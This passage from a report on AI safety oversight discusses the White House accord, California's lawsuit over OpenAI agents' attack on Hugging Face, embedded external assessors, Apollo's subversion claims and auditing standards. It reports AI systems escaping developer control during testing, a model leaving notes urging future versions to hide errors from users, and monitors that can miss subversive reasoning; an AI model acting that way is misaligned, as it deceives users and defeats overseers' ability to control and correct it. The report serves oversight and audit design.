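4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from both groups and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It does not define who counts as independent, what an auditor must test, or what a report must contain, and it does not require companies to publish the results. It also does not specify what the board committee should do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps.

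The accord asks for a better audit than Illinois does in one respect, though Illinois can enforce its narrower audit. An Illinois auditor who finds that a company runs its classifiers as its framework requires can report that the company complied. Under the accord, the auditor should also check whether the classifiers catch dangerous requests.

Several layers of review help only if the reviewers in each layer do their own checking. The Nimrod's reviewers relied on one another's word, and the same could happen under the accord if the outside auditor reads only the internal team's summary and the committee reads only the auditor's.

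OpenAI has cited the accord as a reason for its November agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that chooses and pays its assessors can still get an honest review, but the accord gives the public no way to tell whether it did.

AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813, introduced in California the same year, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems and would give developers of certified systems some protection in lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could also affect the state laws, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It is unclear whether any of these three bills has passed, so anyone planning an audit around them would need to check their status first. The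 accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The case is an early test of what can happen to a company whose conduct doesn't match its public account of its safeguards.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public statements about safety. In the introduction, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. He calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The introduction doesn't identify the documents that contained the assurances, so it is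 unclear whether they include a system card or a safety framework.

The title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 may fit the attack poorly because most categories in its definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law, by contrast, covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice.

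The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents Bonta mentions, and held both named OpenAI entities liable, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The court might count violations differently, such as by the number of misleading statements. For a company of OpenAI's size, court-ordered changes to how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

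OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta separately accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all of the incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

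A board can prepare for this kind of scrutiny by asking for the evidence behind each sentence about safeguards before publication. For example, the claim "We monitor all training runs" should be supported by a list of those runs, and an internal auditor should be able to pick one and find its monitoring records.

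## Outside assessors, internal audit and the board

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards. These assessors are due to see training records and unreleased models, whereas Barrett and colleagues had only a published paper when they reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case. But OpenAI decides how much the assessors see, and within three weeks it was arguing publicly with one of them, Apollo Research, about how much it had promised.

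Outsiders used to mostly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. It also points to models' awareness of being evaluated and the dangers of internal use, and notes that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

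### What OpenAI agreed with each assessor

thezvi quotes OpenAI's announcement, in which each organisation has a different task. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports which of them OpenAI pays.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for a team of six over four months | Paid |
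| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Paid |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; separately, test OpenAI's monitors | Samples of checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a model), transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits |
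| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents, for six weeks | Unpaid, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

If six people worked full-time on Apollo's assessment for four months, it would take 24 person-months, about six times what Barrett and colleagues spent on their review. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much smaller. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

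Apollo can examine only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise will be hard to enforce, because the most damaging records are often confidential too. For example, a record of a grader rewarding a model for cheating would embarrass OpenAI and reveal how it trains its models.

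METR has more freedom than Apollo within its one training run, where it can set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to try next. In November, it had only a preliminary agreement for its second assessment, of the monitors.

Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but a board shouldn't count it as an independent opinion on whether they are safe enough.

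### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (1 October 2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. The claims concern "subversion", a model's attempts to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors. OpenAI's announcement includes a version of the same four claims, and an assessor could test them roughly as follows.

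| Claim | What to examine | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion. | Training tasks, rewards and the reasoning the model wrote during training | Attempts that got around a safeguard and earned a high reward |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion. | OpenAI's test results, and new tests on several checkpoints | An attempt that testers can reproduce |
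| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. | Activity records, alerts and what staff did about them | One confirmed attempt |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. | Models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave | Subversive reasoning that the monitor misses |

Each of these four claims gives an assessor something specific to look for, unlike "the model is aligned", because each is a claim that something did not happen or would not go unnoticed. UA.News mentions a real example relevant to the first claim, in which OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that told its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An assessor with the training records could check whether attempts containing such notes earned higher rewards than similar attempts without them.

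The second claim is weaker in OpenAI's announcement than in Apollo's essay. Apollo wanted evidence that a model has no propensity for subversion, while the announcement requires only that tests do not elicit any. OpenAI could truthfully make the weaker claim about a model that recognised every test and behaved well only while being tested. This claim is easier to check, but somebody still has to argue that the test results indicate how the model behaves elsewhere.

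Reading a sample of the records is not enough to establish the third claim. If an assessor reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions out of a million and finds no attempt, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. That still allows for nearly 1,000 attempts. She also has to be able to recognise an attempt, so the third claim depends on the fourth.

Suppose a model attempts subversion five times during internal use. A monitor with an 80% chance of catching each attempt will miss all five about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003), while one with a 10% chance will miss all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A clean record is therefore strong evidence against such attempts if the company used the first monitor, but almost no evidence if it used the second. Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. If the first report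 relies on the model's written reasoning, the board should treat that report's conclusions as provisional until it has read the second.

In Clymer and colleagues' classification, the first three claims belong to a trustworthiness argument and the fourth supports a control argument. Even if all four were true, OpenAI would need other arguments to cover criminals who misuse a model or employees who give it too much access by mistake.

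### What the assessors can publish

In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for those conclusions. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge for themselves. Apollo calls this right to describe its own working conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

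The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend and OpenAI declines to attest to this, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. To publish that the monitor was off, Apollo would have to find the gap in the monitoring records, which it can do only if those records are within its agreed scope.

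This rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees misremember things and repeat rumours. But OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about retaliation would probably not approach them.

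Transluce describes its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce has editorial control, OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce expects to examine at least one such model. If it found that OpenAI's deception tests work well on a released model and badly on an internal one, it could publish only the first finding, and its public report would be truthful but too favourable.

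The board's Safety and Security Committee gets Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The committee can also talk to the assessors directly, according to Infobae. Its members will therefore often be the only people outside management who know what a redaction hides. They should read the full and public versions side by side and ask whether someone who had read only the public version would reach the same conclusion.

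### Conflicts and disagreements

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and may raise unresolved concerns with the committee directly. It can also ask for more access during the pilot, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Nobody outside OpenAI can overrule a refusal, but publishing it gives the company some reason to grant access.

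OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Checks for conflicts are necessary, but here the company being assessed carries them out. OpenAI has more reason to reject someone who works for a competitor than someone who hopes to work for OpenAI. Anthropic's policy for outside reviews is better on this point because the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

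Transluce will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If all four assessors did the same, a reader could compare their terms without piecing them together from announcements and news reports.

### The objection about access

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall far short of that, and Transluce writes that its access under its own agreement is not comparable to an employee's.

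Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because they show assessors their blind spots.

In an October proposal, METR said assessors would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the proposal. Mother Jones isn't neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but it quotes the footnote.

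OpenAI replies that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to the most important safety claims. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally.

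thezvi welcomes the program and considers all four assessors credible, but he also thinks it breaks Altman's promise. He notices that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. The accord requires much less, so OpenAI could satisfy it without giving anyone an employee's access.

The critics are right about the promise, but narrow access can still be useful. An assessor doesn't need to read anyone's messages to check whether a monitor catches staged violations. Employee-like access matters most for finding problems nobody thought to include in the scope, such as the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers. A board can rely on a narrow assessment if the conclusion is equally narrow. For example, the evidence might be strong enough to conclude that "Apollo found no incentive for subversion in one training run" but not that "Apollo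 found no subversion at OpenAI."

### Apollo's scope in December

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing even the narrower terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

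Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the four claims.

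Given Chen's word "initial", both accounts could be partly true if Meinke described what OpenAI was offering now and Chen was thinking of what might follow. But OpenAI's announcement had promised "selected public and unreleased models" for the first stage alone, and one part of one model's training is clearly less than that. Apollo could use it to test the first claim for that part of the training, but could say almost nothing about internal use. A good result could also easily be misquoted as a verdict on OpenAI's models generally.

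A written list of models, periods and records, attached to the agreement before the announcement, would have made the dispute much easier to settle. The committee should ask for such a list and an explanation of every item OpenAI later removed.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

By 18 November, OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They said they had acted within the company's working norms at the time and had not been the source of a leak to The Information. They believed the norms were changing without clear rules, and that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts.

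Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all had jobs that matter to outside review. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang co-led OpenAI's safety cases program. Balesni worked on alignment tests and had been a founding member of Apollo. His background suggests that people on the two sides of an assessment may know one another well.

Korbak later wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors actually get the same access as employees, and that OpenAI was quietly backing away from Altman's promise. OpenAI says publicly that the assessors' access will deepen over time. This responds to the complaint about the program but doesn't address the complaint about the dismissals.

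The letter gives the view of people who lost their jobs, and a company may have good reasons for a dismissal that it can't discuss publicly. To check both accounts, the committee can ask what reasons OpenAI recorded at the time, what rule it applied, and whether anyone had told staff about that rule. It can also ask the assessors whether employees have become less willing to talk. If so, the assessors' interviews are weaker evidence than they were when OpenAI signed the agreements.

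### METR's report on four companies

METR had already tried a different arrangement between 16 February and 16 March 2026, when it assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms. The process had four steps.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored them.
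2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval.

The report concerns whole companies and doesn't depend on the release of a particular model. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. This schedule suits internal use better than a review before each release would, because a company may use a model internally for months without releasing it.

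The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of Anthropic documents. But a company could withdraw silently at any point before approving its private information for publication, so readers would not know if a fifth company had started and then left. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, while Transluce plans to report every request for access that OpenAI declines.

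METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These choices all favour the companies, so criticism in the report deserves serious attention, but the absence of criticism is much weaker evidence.

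### Whether a paid assessor becomes lenient

An AI developer that chooses and pays its outside assessors has power over them, and they have few other customers for this work. The usual comparison is with credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage securities and could go to a competitor if they disliked the ratings. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

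METR and Transluce avoid part of the problem by taking no fees from OpenAI for these assessments. But METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that an assessor still depends on the company for future access. An unpaid assessor may even have less power to insist on a difficult test, because it has to find the staff and money elsewhere.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes limiting how much a friendly relationship between assessor and developer can affect an assessment. Assessors would design each assessment around the developer's safety claims, try to verify or falsify them, and publish the results. An assessor who has published the claims and tests in advance will find it harder to soften a bad result. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence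 on decisions.

Public disclosure of refused requests, common reporting standards and direct access to the board all help, but the developer still chooses the assessor. To change that, a regulator or an independent trust would have to appoint the assessor and pay it from a fund to which every developer contributed. A developer could still complain about a harsh assessor, but could not replace it with a more lenient one.

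### What internal audit can add

Internal auditors usually have more access than outside assessors, since they can read internal messages, question any employee and return next month. But they are less independent, because the company pays their salaries. In many large companies, the head of internal audit therefore reports to a committee of the board and deals with management mainly on administrative matters. The committee approves the year's audit plan and has a say in hiring or dismissing the head of audit, so that executives can't easily suppress a finding.

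An AI developer could use such a team to check whether outside assessors get what it promised them. Suppose an assessor asks for the monitoring records of four training runs and receives two. The auditors can find out who withheld the other two, whether the stated reason was true, and whether those runs had more alerts. If they did, the committee should know before it reads a favourable assessment of the runs that were supplied.

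Internal auditors can also follow up on what outside assessors find. Transluce's first pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so it should end around mid-January. If Transluce finds that a deception test is weak, the auditors should check in March whether OpenAI has improved it, by looking at the new test and its results themselves. Accepting a note from the testing team that the task is "complete" would repeat the mistake at the Nimrod handover.

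Internal auditors are less suited to judging whether a model's reasoning is legible or whether a test would reveal scheming, unless their team has the right technical skills. The committee can leave those questions to outside specialists and ask internal audit to confirm that the specialists examined the right model, saw complete records and received answers to their findings.

### What a board committee needs to see

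Directors can't read every transcript, and a summary from management may leave out the facts that would change their minds. The cases and guidelines so far suggest seven things that belong at the front of any safety document for a board.

| What to state | Why a board needs it |
|---|---|
| The decision management wants | Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind's safety case supported a release or was exploratory research. |
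| The criterion, and when someone wrote it | Opus 4.6 scored just above a line Anthropic had drawn in advance, and the company then relied mainly on a staff survey. |
| The weakest evidence that the conclusion depends on | METR found that the lowest answer in that survey was "under 50%", which could not support a "very low" risk. |
| Dissent, in full, with the authors' reply | OpenAI's September guidelines require someone to write a dissent and the training team to answer it. |
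| The number of open findings, and what they are | BAE handed over the Nimrod safety case with 40% of the hazards open, and the customer did not notice. |
| The residual risk, and who accepted it | Barrett and colleagues wanted a risk assessment and a recorded acceptance for every remaining defeater. |
| The renewal date, and events that would end the conclusion sooner | Google DeepMind's safety case was meant to hold for about four months, but had no measurable conditions that would end it early. |

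When outside assessors have contributed, the committee also needs a list of what they requested but did not get. It should see the assessors' conclusions in their own words, because "found no evidence of subversion in the records we received" can easily become "found no subversion" in a management summary.

If OpenAI wants to move a model to the next stage in December, Transluce's findings will arrive too late to inform that decision. The committee could ask management to wait, or approve a limited use that ends when the findings arrive. Infobae reports that Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. For that study, the committee could supply the date it received each result and the decisions it made afterwards.

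## How reviewers resolve contradictions in a safety document

A safety document may have several authors and take weeks to write, while the model it describes keeps changing, so two passages can easily disagree. Anthropic's February Risk Report, for instance, called one risk "low for the time being" and, two pages later, "very low". A reviewer who notices such a disagreement has to find out what kind it is, which passage is right, and whether the difference affects the decision.

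### Five kinds of contradiction

| Kind | Example | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| A summary against its evidence | Anthropic wrote that none of 16 staff thought a model met a threshold, though one had never directly answered. | The raw answers |
| Two figures for one quantity | One section says testers attacked a safeguard 400 times, and another says 340. | The test log |
| Different scopes or model versions | "Internal deployment" in Google DeepMind's safety case could mean one company or all of Google. | Definitions and dates |
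| A criterion against the decision taken | The Nimrod's customer accepted a safety case in which 40% of the hazards were still open. | What the people who approved it had read |
| A general rule against a specific exception | A policy requires a security test before staff use any model, and an appendix exempts research prototypes. | Who approved the exception, and when |

The examples about testers and research prototypes are invented.

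A contradiction may look like one kind and turn out to be another. Two detection rates for the same monitor look like conflicting figures for one quantity, but both may be right if the company measured one in March and the other on a newer model in May. The document then needs measurement dates rather than a correction.

Version errors are easy to make, even for people looking for them. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) reports that its own research notes gave the wrong date for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and relied on an old version of Google DeepMind's framework. Samadi corrected both errors and published the corrections. The article, dated 17 June, described version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy as current, but Anthropic moved to version 3.4 within about three weeks.

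Evidence about models goes out of date fastest. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare audits of models, of the systems around them and of a company's governance. They expect conclusions about a model to need frequent re-evaluation because attackers find new ways around its safeguards. Decision rights and escalation routes rarely change. A reviewer with little time should therefore check which version of the model each test used before checking whether the organisation chart is current.

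### What auditing standards require

Financial auditors have long dealt with inconsistent documents, and their rules for doing so are more developed than anything written for AI. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which countries such as Ireland and Australia adopt with local changes. Because these standards govern audits of company accounts, a reviewer of a safety document can borrow from them but can't claim to follow them.

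The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, publishes a version of ISA 500, the auditing standard on evidence. Under that version, if evidence from one source is inconsistent with evidence from another, or there are doubts about whether some information is reliable, the auditor must decide what extra or different checks would resolve the matter and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. The standard doesn't specify which source to believe. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a chapter of the Kenyan accountancy institute's audit manual, explains that the reliability of both sources remains in doubt until someone has done more work. It adds that cost and difficulty are not valid reasons for leaving out a necessary check.

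ISA 500 also requires auditors to evaluate whether information produced by the company is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. Anthropic's staff survey would have failed that test as evidence that a risk was "very low", because its lowest answer was "under 50%".

IAASB (2026) released draft revisions of ISA 500 and two related standards on 5 August, and it aims to finalise them in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). Under the drafts, auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, where they now only have to consider it, according to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). They would also have to design their checks without favouring evidence that agrees with the company or excluding evidence that contradicts it. The new rules would apply to periods beginning about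 18 months after approval, roughly mid-2029. Safety reviewers can adopt the rule about contradictory evidence now, and it addresses the confirmation bias that Leveson saw in safety cases.

IAASB's *ISA 720 (Revised), The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Other Information* (2015) covers the text that a company publishes around its accounts, such as the chairman's statement in an annual report. Under this standard, the auditor reads the text and compares selected items with the accounts. If the two seem inconsistent in a way that matters, the auditor discusses it with management, does further work if necessary, and decides whether the error is in the text, the accounts or the auditor's own understanding of the company. Reviewers of safety documents can easily forget the last possibility, for example when an AI developer has extended its monitoring since they last asked about it.

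Under ISA 720, if the text surrounding a company's accounts is wrong, the auditor asks management to correct it and then checks that the correction was made. If management refuses, the auditor goes to the board. If the board doesn't fix it, the auditor can describe the error in the audit report or withdraw. A safety reviewer could treat test records as the equivalent of the accounts, and a system card or launch announcement as the surrounding text. This is only an analogy, because ISA 720 normally excludes standalone documents such as product responsibility reports. An AI developer's risk report would probably fall outside it even if the same firm audited the developer's accounts.

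Some of the advice in ISA 720 applies to AI almost unchanged. The standard warns auditors that management may be too optimistic about its plans, and that an omission can mislead, as when a company claims to report the performance indicators its managers use but leaves one out. Reviewers have the same reason to be suspicious of a developer that tracks five measures of its monitor and publishes four.

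*ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (IAASA, 2026), the Irish regulator's version of ISA 705, sets out the opinions an auditor can give when a problem remains unresolved. The choice depends on whether the auditor has found an error or lacks evidence, and on how widespread the problem is.

| | Material, but confined to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has enough evidence and finds an error | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair "except for" the error | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
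| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the gap | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

A problem is usually "pervasive" if it extends beyond particular items or affects a large part of the whole. In a safety document, a wrong detection rate for one rarely used tool might justify a qualified opinion, but a wrong definition of "serious incident" would be pervasive because it could affect every detection rate.

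The auditor must describe the problem, quantify its effect where practicable, and show the board the proposed wording. If management restricts the auditor's access, the auditor asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. METR did something like this last step when it used its own tests to make up for weak evidence in Anthropic's report.

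In extremely rare cases, ISA 705 requires auditors to decline to give an opinion (a disclaimer) even though they have enough evidence on each separate uncertainty, because the uncertainties may interact. Uncertainties could interact in the same way in a safety case if a model might be hiding its abilities and a monitor might be missing its misbehaviour. ISA 705 also forbids an auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer from approving one part of the accounts in the same report, since readers might think the two contradict each other. Safety reviewers may not want to copy this rule exactly, because engineers need to know which tests were sound, but they can put that detail in a technical appendix, where it is harder to quote as the overall verdict.

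### Which part of the argument is in doubt

Reviewers can use auditing standards to judge how seriously to take a contradiction, but the standards are less helpful for finding which part of a safety argument it damages. The three kinds of defeater are more helpful for this. Rebutting defeaters challenge the claim, undermining defeaters challenge the evidence, and undercutting defeaters challenge the step from the evidence to the claim.

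*Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, describes a method called eliminative argumentation, which builds on an idea of the philosopher Francis Bacon. In this method, confidence in a claim increases only as people identify reasons to doubt it and remove them. A successful test adds no confidence until someone says which doubt it removes.

Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a medical device whose developer claims that its keypad markings are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs with no user errors. This evidence leaves six doubts. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, cover too few trials, or involve unrepresentative users or conditions. The developer removes four of these doubts, leaving the ones about users and conditions. Goodenough and colleagues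 write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six", and stress that it is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true.

A developer could inflate the count of resolved doubts by adding ten trivial ones and answering them all. It would then report 14|16, meaning 14 of 16 doubts resolved, with the same two problems unsolved. For this reason, Goodenough and colleagues care more about the doubts that remain than about the total, and a board should ask the developer to list the unresolved doubts.

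*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) uses defeaters mainly to challenge the positive argument in a safety case and to record how its authors resolved each doubt. It calls eliminative argumentation a contrary approach "favored by some". Reviewers can use the three categories with either approach.

If a safety document gives two different figures for the same quantity, at least one is wrong. This usually undermines the evidence, and the remedy is to recount or measure again. Evidence from the wrong setting undercuts the inference from the evidence to the conclusion, so the developer needs evidence from the right setting. Failing a criterion rebuts the claim that the system meets it, and better documentation won't fix that. These categories can overlap. For example, Goodenough and colleagues treat a review of an outdated design as undermining, though the review may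 have been accurate about the design the experts saw. However the problem is classified, the developer has to get the current design reviewed.

### From two passages to a finding

A reviewer can combine these sources into a six-step procedure. Some steps are based on a standard, and others are inferences about what would work for AI.

1. Quote both passages word for word, with the date and version of each. ISA 705 requires a description of the problem. Exact quotation is an inference, made because a paraphrase tends to smooth over the disagreement.
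2. Check the definitions, the scope and the versions. ISA 720 suggests comparing the wording and asking whether differences imply different meanings. Checking which model each passage describes is an inference from how quickly models change.
3. Go to the underlying record, such as the test log, the list of sessions or the completed survey forms. This step rests on ISA 500, which requires whatever further checks would resolve the inconsistency.
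4. Ask the author. ISA 720 requires a discussion with management, and puts it before any other checks. Looking at the record first is an inference. A reviewer who has seen the log can judge the author's explanation, and one who hasn't may simply accept it. The question should be in writing and should not hint at the answer that the reviewer expects.
5. Test whether the conclusion survives either reading. The standards ask a related question, whether an error is material, but working through both readings is an inference. If the conclusion survives both, the author can fix the text without delaying the decision. If it survives only one, the decision should wait.
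6. Correct, narrow, qualify or reject. Correction comes from ISA 720, and qualification and rejection correspond to the opinions in ISA 705. Narrowing a claim until the evidence covers it comes from safety-case practice.

Sometimes the author has left the company or nobody kept the log. ISA 720 suggests that management consult a qualified third party when an auditor can't settle a matter. If that doesn't settle it either, the reviewer should report that the evidence is lacking, because a missing log doesn't make either passage more likely to be true.

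A score for the whole document is a poor substitute for the fifth step. Samadi's framework rates documents in eight categories, weighted to total 100, and gives zero to any category in which the document contradicts itself. The heaviest category, safeguards and residual risk, is worth 18 points, so a document that contradicted itself about its safeguards but was perfect in every other category would score 82. Samadi says the score measures the quality of the documentation rather than the safety of the model, and wants a separate label for confidence in the evidence. But a director who sees "82" at the top of a page may well read it as a pass.

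### Which passage governs in the meantime

Resolving a contradiction can take days, and staff need to know what to do until then. If two passages give different instructions, someone can choose one for the time being. But if they give different facts, such as detection rates, the reviewer has to find out the correct rate and can't just choose the newer, stricter or more detailed passage.

The auditing standards described here contain no order of precedence for resolving contradictions, so what follows is inference. Formal theories of argument do allow for one. Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* shows how preferences between arguments can determine which attacks succeed, though someone still has to decide what the preferences are.

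When two passages conflict, the stricter one should normally govern, because a week's delay costs money while a serious incident may be impossible to undo. A more specific passage can override the stricter one if someone with the authority to grant exceptions approved it as an exception before the present case came up. A later passage can override an earlier one if the same body issued both and intended a replacement, so a blog post by the research team does not amend a policy that the board approved.

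Suppose a March policy requires a security test for every model, and an April appendix exempts prototypes. The appendix is newer and more specific, but the policy is stricter. If the board approved the appendix, the exemption holds. If the appendix came only from the team that builds the prototypes, the policy holds until the board reviews the conflict.

An easier case is whether OpenAI's chief executive could overrule a senior reviewer's veto on a training run. The veto should stand until OpenAI says otherwise, because the September 2026 guidelines that contain it are later, more specific and stricter than the 2025 framework.

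Reviewers can't always tell which passage is stricter. Alerting staff to every slightly unusual action sounds stricter than alerting them only to serious ones, but the extra false alarms may slow their response. In that case, the risk owner should choose which passage to follow, in writing and with an expiry date. Without the date, a temporary reading can become company policy that nobody approved.

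### A constructed example

In this invented example, a developer wants its staff to use a new model as a coding agent. One criterion in its safety document is that monitoring must detect at least 90% of serious incidents during internal use. Section 5 reports that the monitor caught 190 of the 200 serious incidents that staff staged in monitored sessions, or 95%. Section 8, written by another team, mentions that the monitor covers 80% of sessions. The summary cites the 95% and concludes that the model meets the criterion.

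Sections 5 and 8 can both be true, because they measure different things. The contradiction is between the two of them together and the summary. Let s be the share of serious incidents that happen in monitored sessions, and u the share of the remaining incidents that people discover some other way. Then

overall detection = 0.95 × s + u × (1 − s).

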